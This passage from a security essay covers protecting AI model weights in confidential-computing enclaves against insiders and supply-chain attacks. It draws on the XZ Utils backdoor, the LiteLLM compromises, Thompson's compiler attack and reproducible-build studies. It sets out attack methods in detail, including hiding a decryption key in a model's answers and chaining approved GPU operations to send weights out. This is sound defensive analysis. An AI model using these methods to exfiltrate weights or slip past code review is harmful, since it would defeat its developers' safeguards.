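using arithmetic in a finite field. Each person receives one point on the curve, from f(1) to f(n). Any *k* points determine the whole polynomial, and therefore f(0) = *K*. With only *k* − 1 points, every possible value of *K* remains equally likely. If *n* is 5 and *k* is 3, a theft needs three dishonest holders. The company can lose two shares and still recover *K*, but losing a third destroys it.

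Where the shares are combined matters as much as the numbers. An employee who combines them on a laptop gets *K*. In Google's version, an authorised program combines them inside a confidential virtual machine. Containment Chamber also uses Shamir shares, along with three KMS keys, each with its own policy. Separate policies add little protection against insiders if one person administers all three.

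Turnkey, a company that builds on Nitro Enclaves, makes a quorum central to its enclave operating system, QuorumOS. Trail of Bits (2025) advised Turnkey on its security architecture, and Turnkey stressed the need to get reproducible builds and verification protocols right. The same need applies to any quorum that approves enclave code, because members who see only a hash have to trust whoever gave it to them unless they can rebuild the program and compare the hashes. A quorum also slows urgent repairs, since enough members must be reachable and take time to understand what they are approving.

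Keeping the KMS offline until an enclave needs it limits when a thief can act. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for either a person or an automated system to connect it. Automation is quicker, but an attacker who controls the automated system can bring the KMS online at will. If a person has to connect it, a crashed server cannot load the weights again until someone responds. Keeping the KMS offline also helps less as a service grows, because a large fleet starts new servers so often that its KMS would seldom be offline. An offline KMS therefore seems best suited to models that run on a few stable machines, or to backup copies that the developer rarely needs to decrypt.

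## NVIDIA's GPU inference stack and the limits of code review

Requiring many people to approve a new enclave program gives little protection unless they understand what the program does. A program that only guards a key can be short, but running a large model on GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic, takes millions of lines of code from several organisations. Much of that code can access the decrypted weights.

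NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference architecture for running a proprietary model on machines that the model's owner doesn't control. The owner packages the serving program and the files it needs in a container. Each group of containers runs inside its own confidential virtual machine.

### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA lists several things that this kind of protection does not stop:

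- a malicious guest image (the software that runs inside the virtual machine) supplied by the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine
- an application that logs users' prompts and answers
- a compromised attestation or key-release administrator
- side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through timing
- physical attack

The operator can also switch the machine off or refuse to start it.

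NVIDIA describes the malicious image as coming from the model provider, which suggests a danger mainly to the customer's data. The same gap also puts the provider's own weights at risk, because an employee of the provider could plant a leak in the image.

NVIDIA writes that the parties can usually agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules and a key release policy without unrestricted access to each other's source code. It suggests that high-assurance deployments may still need source review or an outside audit. These would presumably include deployments by a developer worried about state-backed theft of its best model.

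### The layers that can reach the weights

Unlike a process enclave, a confidential virtual machine adds a whole guest operating system to the trusted computing base. But it can support several terabytes of memory (*OTRO*, 2026), which suits large models.

Confidential GPUs add to this base, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's still require an enclave on the host's CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the verifier checks separate reports from an Intel CPU and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole attestation chain passes.

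The table lists the main layers from the hardware upward.

| Layer | Role | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| CPU microcode and security firmware | Isolates the virtual machine and supports attestation | Closed |
| GPU firmware | Isolates GPU memory and supports GPU attestation | Closed |
| Guest kernel, usually Linux | Manages the virtual machine's memory and devices | Open |
| GPU driver | Moves data and commands between CPU and GPU | Partly open |
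| CUDA libraries | Supply NVIDIA's routines for GPU arithmetic | Mostly closed |
| Container software and startup system | Start the serving program and deliver its secrets | Mostly open |
| PyTorch or a similar framework | Turns the model into a series of GPU operations | Open |
| Serving engine | Loads the weights, schedules prompts and returns answers | Open or proprietary |

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux GPU kernel modules but distributes its GPU firmware and core CUDA libraries as compiled binaries. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, cites the published source code.

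The Linux kernel alone had more than 28 million lines of code in 2020, according to Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. Someone who read 1,000 lines every working day would need more than a century to finish. Drivers made up 62% of the kernel, so more than ten million lines would remain without them, although any single build compiles only some of those lines. NVIDIA's reference architecture uses a cut-down guest system for this reason, but that system still needs a GPU driver.

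An enclave program that only holds a key and releases it under fixed rules is far smaller than a GPU inference stack. It needs no GPU driver, CUDA library, AI framework or serving engine. In a process enclave it doesn't need a guest kernel either, and a small team could realistically read every line. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) requires developers to put only the minimum necessary code in each enclave. It warns that moving an unmodified virtual machine into an enclave may be less secure than splitting the work up.

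To catch malicious changes by its own employees, a company has to read much less code than the stack's total line count. Most of the stack arrives unchanged from outside suppliers, so the company can compare its copy with the published one and review only the differences. This doesn't remove the risk of a malicious dependency, but it lets reviewers concentrate on the serving engine, the configuration and any private changes to the framework, which are the parts that employees edit most and that change most often.

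### Why a leak can look like normal service

An inference program must read the weights to calculate an answer, and it must send that answer to someone outside the enclave. A reviewer looking for theft therefore cannot simply forbid code that reads the weights from also sending data out.

A harmful program could hide information about the weights in the wording, length or timing of its answers. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a slightly unusual choice doesn't prove that the program is leaking anything. Logs and performance statistics also leave the enclave, and the Confidential Computing Consortium tells developers to check that neither reveals secrets. The harmful code might be a few lines in a routine that selects words or formats a log entry.

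NVIDIA's design may make the weights easier to steal. According to NVIDIA, a component in the virtual machine completes the key release by exposing the decrypted key directly to the AI container. An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, while the weights may fill a terabyte. A malicious serving program would therefore need to leak only the key, which fits in a single answer, though its author would also need a copy of the encrypted weights. An alarm for unusually large transfers would probably miss the key.

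### Harmful combinations of approved operations

Even a complete review of each piece of code may not prevent a leak. A GPU runs small programs called GPU kernels (unrelated to the operating system's kernel), and software on the CPU decides which of them run, in what order and on what data. A company can require a valid signature on every GPU kernel, but these signatures don't cover how someone later combines the kernels.

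*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that develops RAND's highest security level, calls the resulting threat a composition attack. A compromised host arranges small, individually authorised operations into a sequence that sends confidential data out. For example, inference requires copying data and returning results, but the host could combine these operations to steal weights by copying them into the results. According to the draft, current accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent this.

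The draft is about a hostile host, but the same reasoning applies to an employee who writes the software that issues the commands. A reviewer who approves each operation separately has not approved every possible sequence of them. The number of sequences quickly becomes too large to check one by one. Just 20 operations can form 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ten-step sequences, before counting the different data each step could use. A reviewer needs either a short list of permitted sequences or a general argument that no sequence can leak the weights.

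### How often people catch harmful changes

Experiments on security review give little reason to expect a reviewer to notice a well-hidden leak. In 2013 researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

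In an online experiment, 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They found the flaw much more easily when a familiar attack was visible. Prompting them before a second review helped, but many still missed the flaw when no such attack was apparent. A leak of model weights has no standard form that most programmers would recognise, so reviewers may need training in what to look for.

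Wu and Lu, of the University of Minnesota, provide evidence from a large project in actual use. They studied flaws in which the Linux kernel uses memory after releasing it, and compared those that maintainers blocked with those that maintainers let through between January 2015 and August 2020. They defined the catch rate as

catch rate = flaws caught ÷ (flaws caught + flaws merged)

The rate was 56.6% in the baseline group and 19.4% for flaws involving concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time. Wu and Lu regard these rates as upper bounds because the count omits merged flaws that nobody has found yet. They may also have missed some flaws that maintainers caught, which would make the true rate higher.

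Developers presumably introduced most of these flaws by accident. A saboteur could choose a kind of flaw that reviewers often miss, and Wu and Lu note that someone whose patch fails can submit another. Repeated attempts are riskier inside a company, where each rejected change has an employee's name on it.

Wu and Lu also ran a live test on Linux maintainers that became notorious. According to *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (2020), they emailed the maintainers three small patches, each of which fixed a minor bug but would have introduced a more serious one. They planned to reveal the problem as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, and they report that none of the patches entered the kernel.

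Critics objected that the maintainers had never agreed to take part, and Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper because they had not obtained appropriate consent and approval. A Linux Foundation review board confirmed that none of the buggy code reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

Accounts differ on whether the maintainers would have caught the flaws themselves. The Linux news site LWN, quoted in destinyland's Slashdot post *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, found that maintainers accepted none of the three patches with real bugs, though not always because of the bugs. A fourth patch was valid because the researchers made a mistake when they tried to insert a bug. Three patches are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the researchers'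 interventions make the result harder to interpret. The historical catch rates are more informative, and the paper was withdrawn for reasons unrelated to them.

A small team guarding an enclave program might do better than Linux's overstretched volunteers. It has less code to read, can test every change and can insist on explanations. But even if each of two reviewers independently had a 57% chance of catching a harmful change, both would miss it about 18% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a change that confuses one reviewer is likely to confuse the other.

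### AI reviewers and automatic backdoor detection

AI coding tools have increased the amount of code that companies must review, and many companies now use AI to help review it. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested AI code review at Airbnb on real vulnerabilities that the company had since fixed. An AI agent reviewed the code without being told what was wrong, and a second AI judged whether the agent's findings would have dealt with the known flaw.

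OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at reviewing proposed code changes, finding 57% of the flaws in 40 cases (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%). The researchers had revised its instructions after studying its failures, so this score may be somewhat inflated. When the agents searched a codebase that already contained a flaw, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 69% in 49 cases (56% to 81%). Newer models may do better. The results come from one company's code, and the flaws were not deliberate weight leaks.

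Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's first test excluded vulnerabilities that took several changes to create. For example, a programmer adds vulnerable code that is switched off, and a later change switches it on. An insider could similarly split a leak across several changes so that no single change looks dangerous. A reviewer who sees only the latest change might miss the leak, and the 57% figure doesn't measure how often AI would catch it.

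AI reviewers can also be swayed by how an author describes a change. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) tested this with 1,062 deliberately harmful proposals and found a large gap between reviewers built on proprietary models and those built on open-weight models.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that compares how the old and new versions of a program behave when they run. Lily feeds the new version many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. It raises an alarm if an input triggers a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and did not occur with the same input in the old one.

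| Test | Backdoored cases | Safe cases | Average detection rate | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual code changes | 13 | 432 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Complete releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% |

These are good results for conventional backdoors, which often start an unexpected program or open an unexpected connection. But hiding a key in an answer might not require an unusual system call, because a serving engine already reads the weights and sends answers. Lily would also need inputs that happen to trigger the leak. Lily therefore seems more useful for catching a crude change to a serving engine than a carefully disguised one.

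Human review, AI review and behavioural testing miss different problems, so using all three should catch more than any one alone. None of these studies measured how often the combination would catch an insider who knew which checks the company used and could test a change against them beforehand.

### Ways to reduce the code that needs review

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's generic loader is small enough for reviewers to examine closely. But it starts a serving engine that also has access to the weights, so that engine needs review too. The loader offers more protection if it decrypts the weights itself and never gives the key to the engine. A malicious engine would then have to leak the weights themselves, which are much larger than a key and harder to send out unnoticed.

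Another option is to let the engine call only functions on an approved list, as Trask and colleagues do. This stops the hidden code from opening a secret network connection, but that code still calculates the answer that visible code will send, so it could still leak weights inside the answer.

The method was also hard to apply to a real model. In their test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Trask and colleagues judged that replacing Google's proprietary functions with open-source ones would take too much engineering work, so some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the list. The outside evaluators knew this and accepted it.

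Thiergart and colleagues suggest defending against composition attacks with fused GPU kernels, which combine several operations into one larger program. This gives a hostile host fewer pieces to rearrange. The developer must still verify that the fused kernels cannot leak data, alone or together. Fusing kernels doesn't require new features from the chip vendor, but it may make the developer's software more complex. A developer that often changes its models would also have to rebuild and verify the kernels often.

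*Ascend-CC* (2024) instead describes a design that trusts only the accelerator, not the host or its CPU. The accelerator receives the model and data in encrypted form, so the host's operating system, drivers and framework never have access to the unencrypted weights. The researchers modified the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A chip and ran language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, Ascend-CC's firmware also checks that tasks run in an approved sequence, which addresses composition directly. Memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, by contrast, still depend on a CPU enclave. However, moving protection into the accelerator makes its firmware responsible for more, which gives the vendor's firmware developers more power. Whoever approves the task sequence can also approve a harmful one. Thiergart and colleagues list as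 an open question whether sequence checks or fused kernels are practical for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, could give stronger assurance than reading the code. Proofs take more work as programs grow, so only small components are realistic candidates: the loader, the code that checks attestations and perhaps individual GPU kernels.

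It is difficult even to write a specification for the serving engine. Nobody can prove that the answers reveal nothing about the weights, because every answer depends on them. A more useful specification would require each answer to equal a fixed function of the weights, the prompt and a random number that the engine doesn't control, so the engine couldn't hide a message in its wording. Proving that an engine meets this specification is harder on GPUs, because they can round the same calculation differently when its steps run in a different order. The specification would also have to cover timing, answer length and logs, or a malicious author could leak the weights through those instead.

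## The XZ Utils backdoor and attacks through dependencies and compilers

A company can check that nobody has altered its copy of an outside program by comparing it with the published version. This check doesn't help if the published version is malicious, as happened in early 2024 with XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools that many Linux systems include. The attacker was one of the project's official maintainers.

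### How a stranger became a maintainer

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils alone, as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan's second patch fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, and other useful contributions followed.

From April 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that patches took too long. They pressed Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had made it hard to keep up, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Cox thinks these accounts were probably fake, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet.

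By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release. Two days later Tan changed the settings of Google's automated bug-finding service to send its reports about XZ to Tan. In June another unknown account contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on.

### How the release archive differed from the repository

Like many projects, XZ published its source code in two forms. The public repository records every change. The release archive is a single compressed file, which Linux distributions commonly use to build their packages. The archive normally contains some extra build files, so a difference between the two doesn't look suspicious. Tan divided the attack between them:

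1. On 23 February 2024 Tan added test files with hidden code to the repository. The project already kept deliberately damaged files there for testing, many of them made by hand, so reviewers had no readable source to check them against.
2. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. Its archive included an altered build script that was not in the repository.
3. When a distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to the XZ library.
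4. On some Linux systems the remote login program loads that library. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on such a machine without logging in.

Tan signed the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so a signature check would have succeeded. Collin (Larhzu) confirms this in *xz backdoor* and adds that the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the repository.

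### How an engineer found it

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a Debian test system were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was giving errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to the official xz archives and published a warning on 29 March. The distributions that had adopted the bad versions had mostly put them only in pre-release systems.

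Such a backdoor would be harder to find in a running enclave. Freund used a debugger and a record of the processor's steps, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic list breakpoints, traces and counters among the features that an enclave disables. A developer could run the same image outside an enclave with dummy weights, but the backdoor might then stay inactive. Freund found that the XZ backdoor seemed to detect some debugging tools, and that it didn't slow the login program when that program was started normally from a command line.

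Tan's method may not be unique. In April 2024 two foundations that support open-source software reported a failed but credible attempt to take over another project, according to Openwall (2024).

### A maintainer as an insider of the enclave

If a developer had included the backdoored library in an enclave image and approved the image's measurement, attestation would have succeeded. Tan would then have had much the same power as an enclave code author, even though the developer had never hired or vetted Tan.

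Two-person approval would have covered the update to XZ, but the approvers would have seen a new version number, a valid signature and a plausible list of improvements. To find the backdoor, they would have had to compare the release archive with the repository and ask about one odd build script.

They might not have known they were using XZ, because the login program, OpenSSH, doesn't use it directly. But Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and manages programs on Linux, and systemd's library loaded XZ's library. An enclave's developers therefore have to review indirect dependencies too. A library can normally read all the memory of the process that loads it, so a compression library inside a serving engine could read the weights.

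Tan also nearly became a maintainer in the Linux kernel, which confidential virtual machines usually run. On 20 March 2024 Collin proposed listing Tan as a joint maintainer of the kernel's XZ code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm.

Malicious code in an enclave still needs a way to send out what it steals. Ordinary malware contacts the attacker's server, but the enclave's network rules can block that connection. To hide the key in the model's answers instead, whoever wrote the code would need detailed knowledge of the serving program. An outside maintainer would usually lack this knowledge unless the developer had published the enclave's source code for users to audit.

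### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers can also take over a trusted project's release process without becoming maintainers. In 2026 this happened twice to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets programs call more than 100 AI services through one interface. LiteLLM normally handles passwords and access keys for those services, not model weights.

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. Attackers who had compromised Trivy obtained a token, a kind of password for software, and used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the date as 24 March and puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to removal. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the store.

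People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40–50% of installs were fetching whatever version was newest. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. People noticed it because a bug in it crashed infected machines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Markovic (2026) reported in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* that in August a security company linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

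LiteLLM then separated its release system from its main code, began signing its container images and replaced long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones. These changes did not prevent the second attack, on 21 October, in which the official release system built and signed the malicious version, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary from the Korean forum PyTorchKR.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key itself. On 10 October the attacker used it to get a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

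LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week it had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any two engineers were enough. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule, but thinks they used separate identities to attract less attention.

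A thief with two accounts could defeat a two-person rule for enclave code in the same way. The physical device would have been a stronger barrier only if the account owner couldn't switch off the requirement. The attacker used the owner's token to bypass restrictions on the release repository after failing to get a change approved there in the usual way.

The malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters, and infected container images remained available for up to two and a half hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. PyTorchKR cautions that the count includes automated copies, so fewer machines may have been infected. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials.

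Such an attack could expose encrypted weights even if LiteLLM never ran inside an enclave. If a key administrator had installed it on a work computer, the attacker could have stolen the administrator's AWS credentials and edited the key policy, as Dana did.

### Pinning, waiting and building from source

Three common precautions would have had different effects in these cases. Pinning means specifying an exact version of a dependency instead of accepting the newest. An adoption delay means refusing any version until it has been public for some time. Building from source means compiling the code in the public repository instead of using the project's packages or archives.

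| Attack | Pinning an earlier version | Three-day delay | Building from the public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, February–March 2024 | Effective until the next upgrade | Ineffective | Effective |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Effective | Effective | Effective |

In March, LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies. In October, some of the infected images had general labels such as "latest", so users who relied on them were exposed.

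A pin is safest when it includes the package's hash, because otherwise an attacker might be able to add a malicious file to an existing version. PyPI now makes this harder by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Willison (2026). But a hash only guarantees that the developer receives the same file each time, so a developer who had pinned Tan's archive by its hash would still have received the backdoor.

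PyPI suggests waiting three days before installing new releases, and Willison calls such delays probably the best current defence. The malicious XZ release was public for 34 days before Freund's warning, so a delay would have had to last about five weeks to avoid it. Tan and apparent accomplices also pressed Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions quickly. A delay helps only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. If everyone waited, that would mainly have to be the researchers and automated tools that scan new packages.

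Waiting also postpones security fixes, so some update tools skip the delay for those fixes, but an attacker may be able to present a malicious version as an urgent fix. A developer with a small enclave program can probably tolerate a longer delay than most software companies, because the program has few dependencies and rarely needs new features.

Building XZ from its repository would have left out Tan's altered script. Arch Linux switched to doing this on the day Freund privately reported the problem. Building from the repository would not have helped if Tan had put the whole attack there, although more people might then have seen it. The LiteLLM repository contained no malicious code in either attack, so anyone who compared the packages with it could have found the extra code. A similar comparison might have exposed the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which attackers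 changed the program during the build.

Developers also need to treat their build machines as possibly infected after such an attack. Debian stopped its builds on 30 March 2024 to reinstall its build machines, in case the backdoor had spread to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that malware can get into the saved template a company uses to create new build machines.

### Thompson's "trusting trust" attack

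Building from clean source still requires a compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears in no source code. The attack works because many compilers are written in the language they compile, so people build each new version with an older one.

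1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source: when compiling the login program, insert a backdoor. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can find this rule.
2. The attacker adds another rule: when compiling the compiler itself, insert both rules.
3. The attacker builds this altered source with a clean compiler, which produces an infected compiler binary.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source and distributes the infected binary.

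The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But when someone uses the infected binary to rebuild the compiler, the binary detects that it is compiling the compiler and inserts both rules again. The new compiler therefore also adds the backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.

Thompson warned against trusting other people's code, especially code from companies that employ people like him. An infected compiler could insert a backdoor into the enclave program that decrypts the weights. Reproducible builds would not reveal the attack if everyone used the same infected compiler, because they would all get the same infected binary and the same measurement.

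Similar attacks have occurred outside the laboratory. Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, altered one of the standard libraries of the Delphi programming system, not the compiler itself. Programs compiled with an infected copy of Delphi then carried the virus and could infect other copies.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a way to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. Let *A* be the compiler's source code and *a* the suspect binary. Let *T* be a different compiler that can also compile *A*, and write *T*(*A*) for the binary that *T* produces from *A*.

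1. Check that *a*(*A*) = *a*, meaning that the suspect compiler reproduces itself exactly.
2. Use the other compiler to build *x* = *T*(*A*).
3. Use the result to build *y* = *x*(*A*).
4. Compare *y* with *a*, bit for bit.

The binaries *x* and *a* will normally differ, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But if *a* faithfully implements *A*, as *x* does, the two should produce identical output when they compile the same source, which makes *y* equal to *a*. If only *a* contains Thompson's hidden rules, only *a* inserts them into its output, so *y* and *a* differ.

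Wheeler published the method in 2005 with a test on a small C compiler. In his 2009 dissertation, he applied it to GCC, a major open-source compiler, using Intel's compiler as *T*.

*T* can contain malicious code as long as that code doesn't affect this test. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers in compatible ways, which is harder if the compilers come from unrelated organisations or different decades. The computer running the test must also be trustworthy, or it could falsify the comparison. The compiler must produce the same output each time, since a timestamp in the binary would cause a false alarm. Most importantly, a match proves only that *a* corresponds to *A*, so someone still has to read *A* for malicious code.

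### Building a compiler from almost nothing

Full-source bootstrapping starts with a program small enough to check by hand instead of a large compiler binary. The builder uses this program to build a slightly more capable one, and after several such steps has a simple C compiler. That compiler can build an old version of GCC, which can then build a modern one.

The developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, announced in 2023 that they had reduced the starting program to 357 bytes. StageX, a set of software packages for building other programs securely, takes a similar approach. Several of its maintainers also rebuild the packages independently and sign the matching results, so a single maintainer should not be able to substitute a different binary.

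Guix still relies on a prebuilt interpreter to run the build steps, and on an existing operating system and processor. Some languages also need a long chain of compilers. Rust, a popular choice for enclave programs, normally needs the previous version of its compiler to build each new one. Builders can start from mrustc, an independent compiler written in C++, and work forward through the later versions.

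Bootstrapping would not have stopped Tan, because even an untampered compiler turns malicious source code into a malicious program. Bootstrapping removes the compiler's earlier developers from the list of people who could secretly alter an enclave program, but the maintainers of every dependency remain on that list. A developer therefore has to combine bootstrapping with source review.

### GPU compilers

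GPU code is the hardest part of the stack to build from source. A program for an NVIDIA GPU is normally compiled to an intermediate language called PTX, which a tool called *ptxas* translates into the GPU's own instructions. NVIDIA distributes *ptxas* only as a binary, and its graphics driver includes a similar translator that can compile code while a program is running. Even Triton, an open-source compiler that many AI developers use, relies on *ptxas* to translate PTX.

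Without the source code of *ptxas*, NVIDIA's translator for GPU programs, nobody outside the company can bootstrap it or check it by diverse double-compiling. A malicious NVIDIA employee, or someone who had broken into the company's build system, could in principle make *ptxas* alter the GPU programs that process the weights so that the model's answers carried hidden information.

NVIDIA gives the same tools to many customers, any of whom might notice a malicious GPU compiler, which is one reason to think such an attack unlikely. However, the XZ backdoor also went to everyone and was inserted only into certain kinds of build. A malicious GPU compiler could similarly insert a backdoor only when compiling a popular serving engine, whose code is often public.

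Attackers have already used a simpler method to distribute malware in place of a GPU compiler. In December 2022, PyTorch's developers reported that someone had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as PyTorch's package for the Triton compiler. For about five days, Linux users who installed the experimental version of PyTorch in the usual way received the malicious package, which stole files and passwords. Pinning the package by its hash would have prevented this.

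A developer that cannot verify a closed toolchain can still limit the damage from it. The developer can pin one version by its hash, compile all GPU programs in advance on an isolated machine, and prevent the driver from compiling anything inside the enclave. A later compromise of NVIDIA's tools would not affect the enclave until the developer updated them. Engineers can also compare the GPU's results with those of an independent program on an ordinary processor. This would catch constant tampering, but probably not code that activates only on a secret trigger.

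AMD publishes the source code of its main GPU compiler and documents its chips' instructions, so a developer could build that compiler with a bootstrapped toolchain. But moving a large model to AMD chips takes considerable work, and much of the chips' firmware is still closed.

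## A study of 115 enclave deployments and whether their builds can be reproduced

The attackers who broke into SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, tampered with its build server and left the source code that its programmers reviewed unchanged. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate the attack, describes a hidden program on that server. Every second, the program checked whether anyone was compiling SolarWinds' Orion product. When a build began, it replaced one source file with a backdoored version before the compiler read it, then restored the original afterwards. It made the swap only if the original was the version the attackers expected, because a failed build might have led the programmers to investigate.

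SolarWinds then signed the backdoored program and sent it to customers as a normal update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The signature was genuine, and anyone who read the source repository would have found nothing wrong.

A similar attack on an AI company could add code that leaks the weights to an enclave program, and a policy administrator would probably approve the new measurement because it came from the company's own build server. Rebuilding the program from the same source on another machine can expose the change, but only if untampered builds always match, since a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering when builds normally differ.

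Exact matches matter more for enclaves than for most software. Even a different timestamp changes the measurement completely, and comparing two measurements does not show where the binaries differ.

### How many enclave programs outsiders can rebuild

In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders could rebuild real enclave programs and get the official measurements. They started with 232 applications from a public list of open-source projects for Intel's SGX and 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They kept projects that run in an enclave or supply part of what runs there, and dropped any that were inactive or marked as unsuitable for production. They also dropped marketplace products that customers could buy only after contacting the vendor. This left 115 deployments.

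To check a build, an outsider needs both the source code with build instructions and a reference, either the official measurement or an official binary to calculate it from. Of the 115 deployments, 88 (77%) lacked one or both, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 80%. Of those 88, 59 published their source but no reference, so people could read and compile the code but had nothing to compare the result with.

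Wilde and colleagues tried to build the other 27. Two would not compile because some dependencies were no longer available. Seven produced the official measurement with only public documentation, and three more did after their developers supplied missing details. These ten successes are 8.7% of all 115 deployments and 37% of the 27 that anyone could test. The second figure better reflects the technical difficulty, because the first counts every project that published no reference as a failure.

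One of the seven was the enclave that the messaging app Signal uses to find which of a user's contacts are on Signal (contact discovery), so a widely used service can meet this standard.

None of the academic projects was reproducible. Wilde and colleagues compared the other 84 by their main build system.

| Main build system | Projects | Reproducible | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 43% |
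| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5% |

Docker packages a program with the software it needs, following instructions in a Dockerfile. Those instructions may install whatever version of a library is newest that day, so two people using the same Dockerfile can get different results. Nix avoids this by requiring a hash for every input, and Bazel and Yocto also let developers specify exact inputs in advance.

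The differences between build systems are statistically significant (p = 0.012), but only seven projects used Bazel, Nix or Yocto, so one more success would have raised their rate by 14 percentage points. Developers who care about reproducibility may be more likely to choose these tools, so the tools probably don't explain the whole gap. Outsiders could reproduce 6 of 65 SGX projects, 4 of 14 on AMD's SEV-SNP and none of 3 on Intel's TDX, but these differences between enclave types could be due to chance (p = 0.099).

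### Why honest builds differ

Many mismatches had mundane causes. CCF, a Microsoft framework behind one of Azure's ledger services, compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement because the binary depended on the name of the folder in which Microsoft had built it. When Microsoft's developers supplied the name, the measurement matched. Wilde and colleagues reproduced a newer version of CCF for AMD chips, which has fuller instructions, without help.

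Gramine, which lets ordinary programs run inside SGX, had undisclosed build dependencies. Its documentation described building on one version of Linux, but its developers had built the official release on another, with particular libraries and compiler settings. Wilde and colleagues had to recreate that setup before their build matched the official release. They could not do the same for software from Ternoa, a blockchain project, because even its developers no longer knew every dependency.

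The problem is more serious for Secret Network, a blockchain that promises to keep its users' contracts private, because its official SGX enclave contains a signature made with a key that the developers keep secret. No outsider can produce the same file, so users can read the source code but must trust the developers that the enclave runs it. SGX versions of two popular server programs, NGINX and MongoDB, can't be reproduced either, because each build creates a new security certificate and includes it in the measured image.

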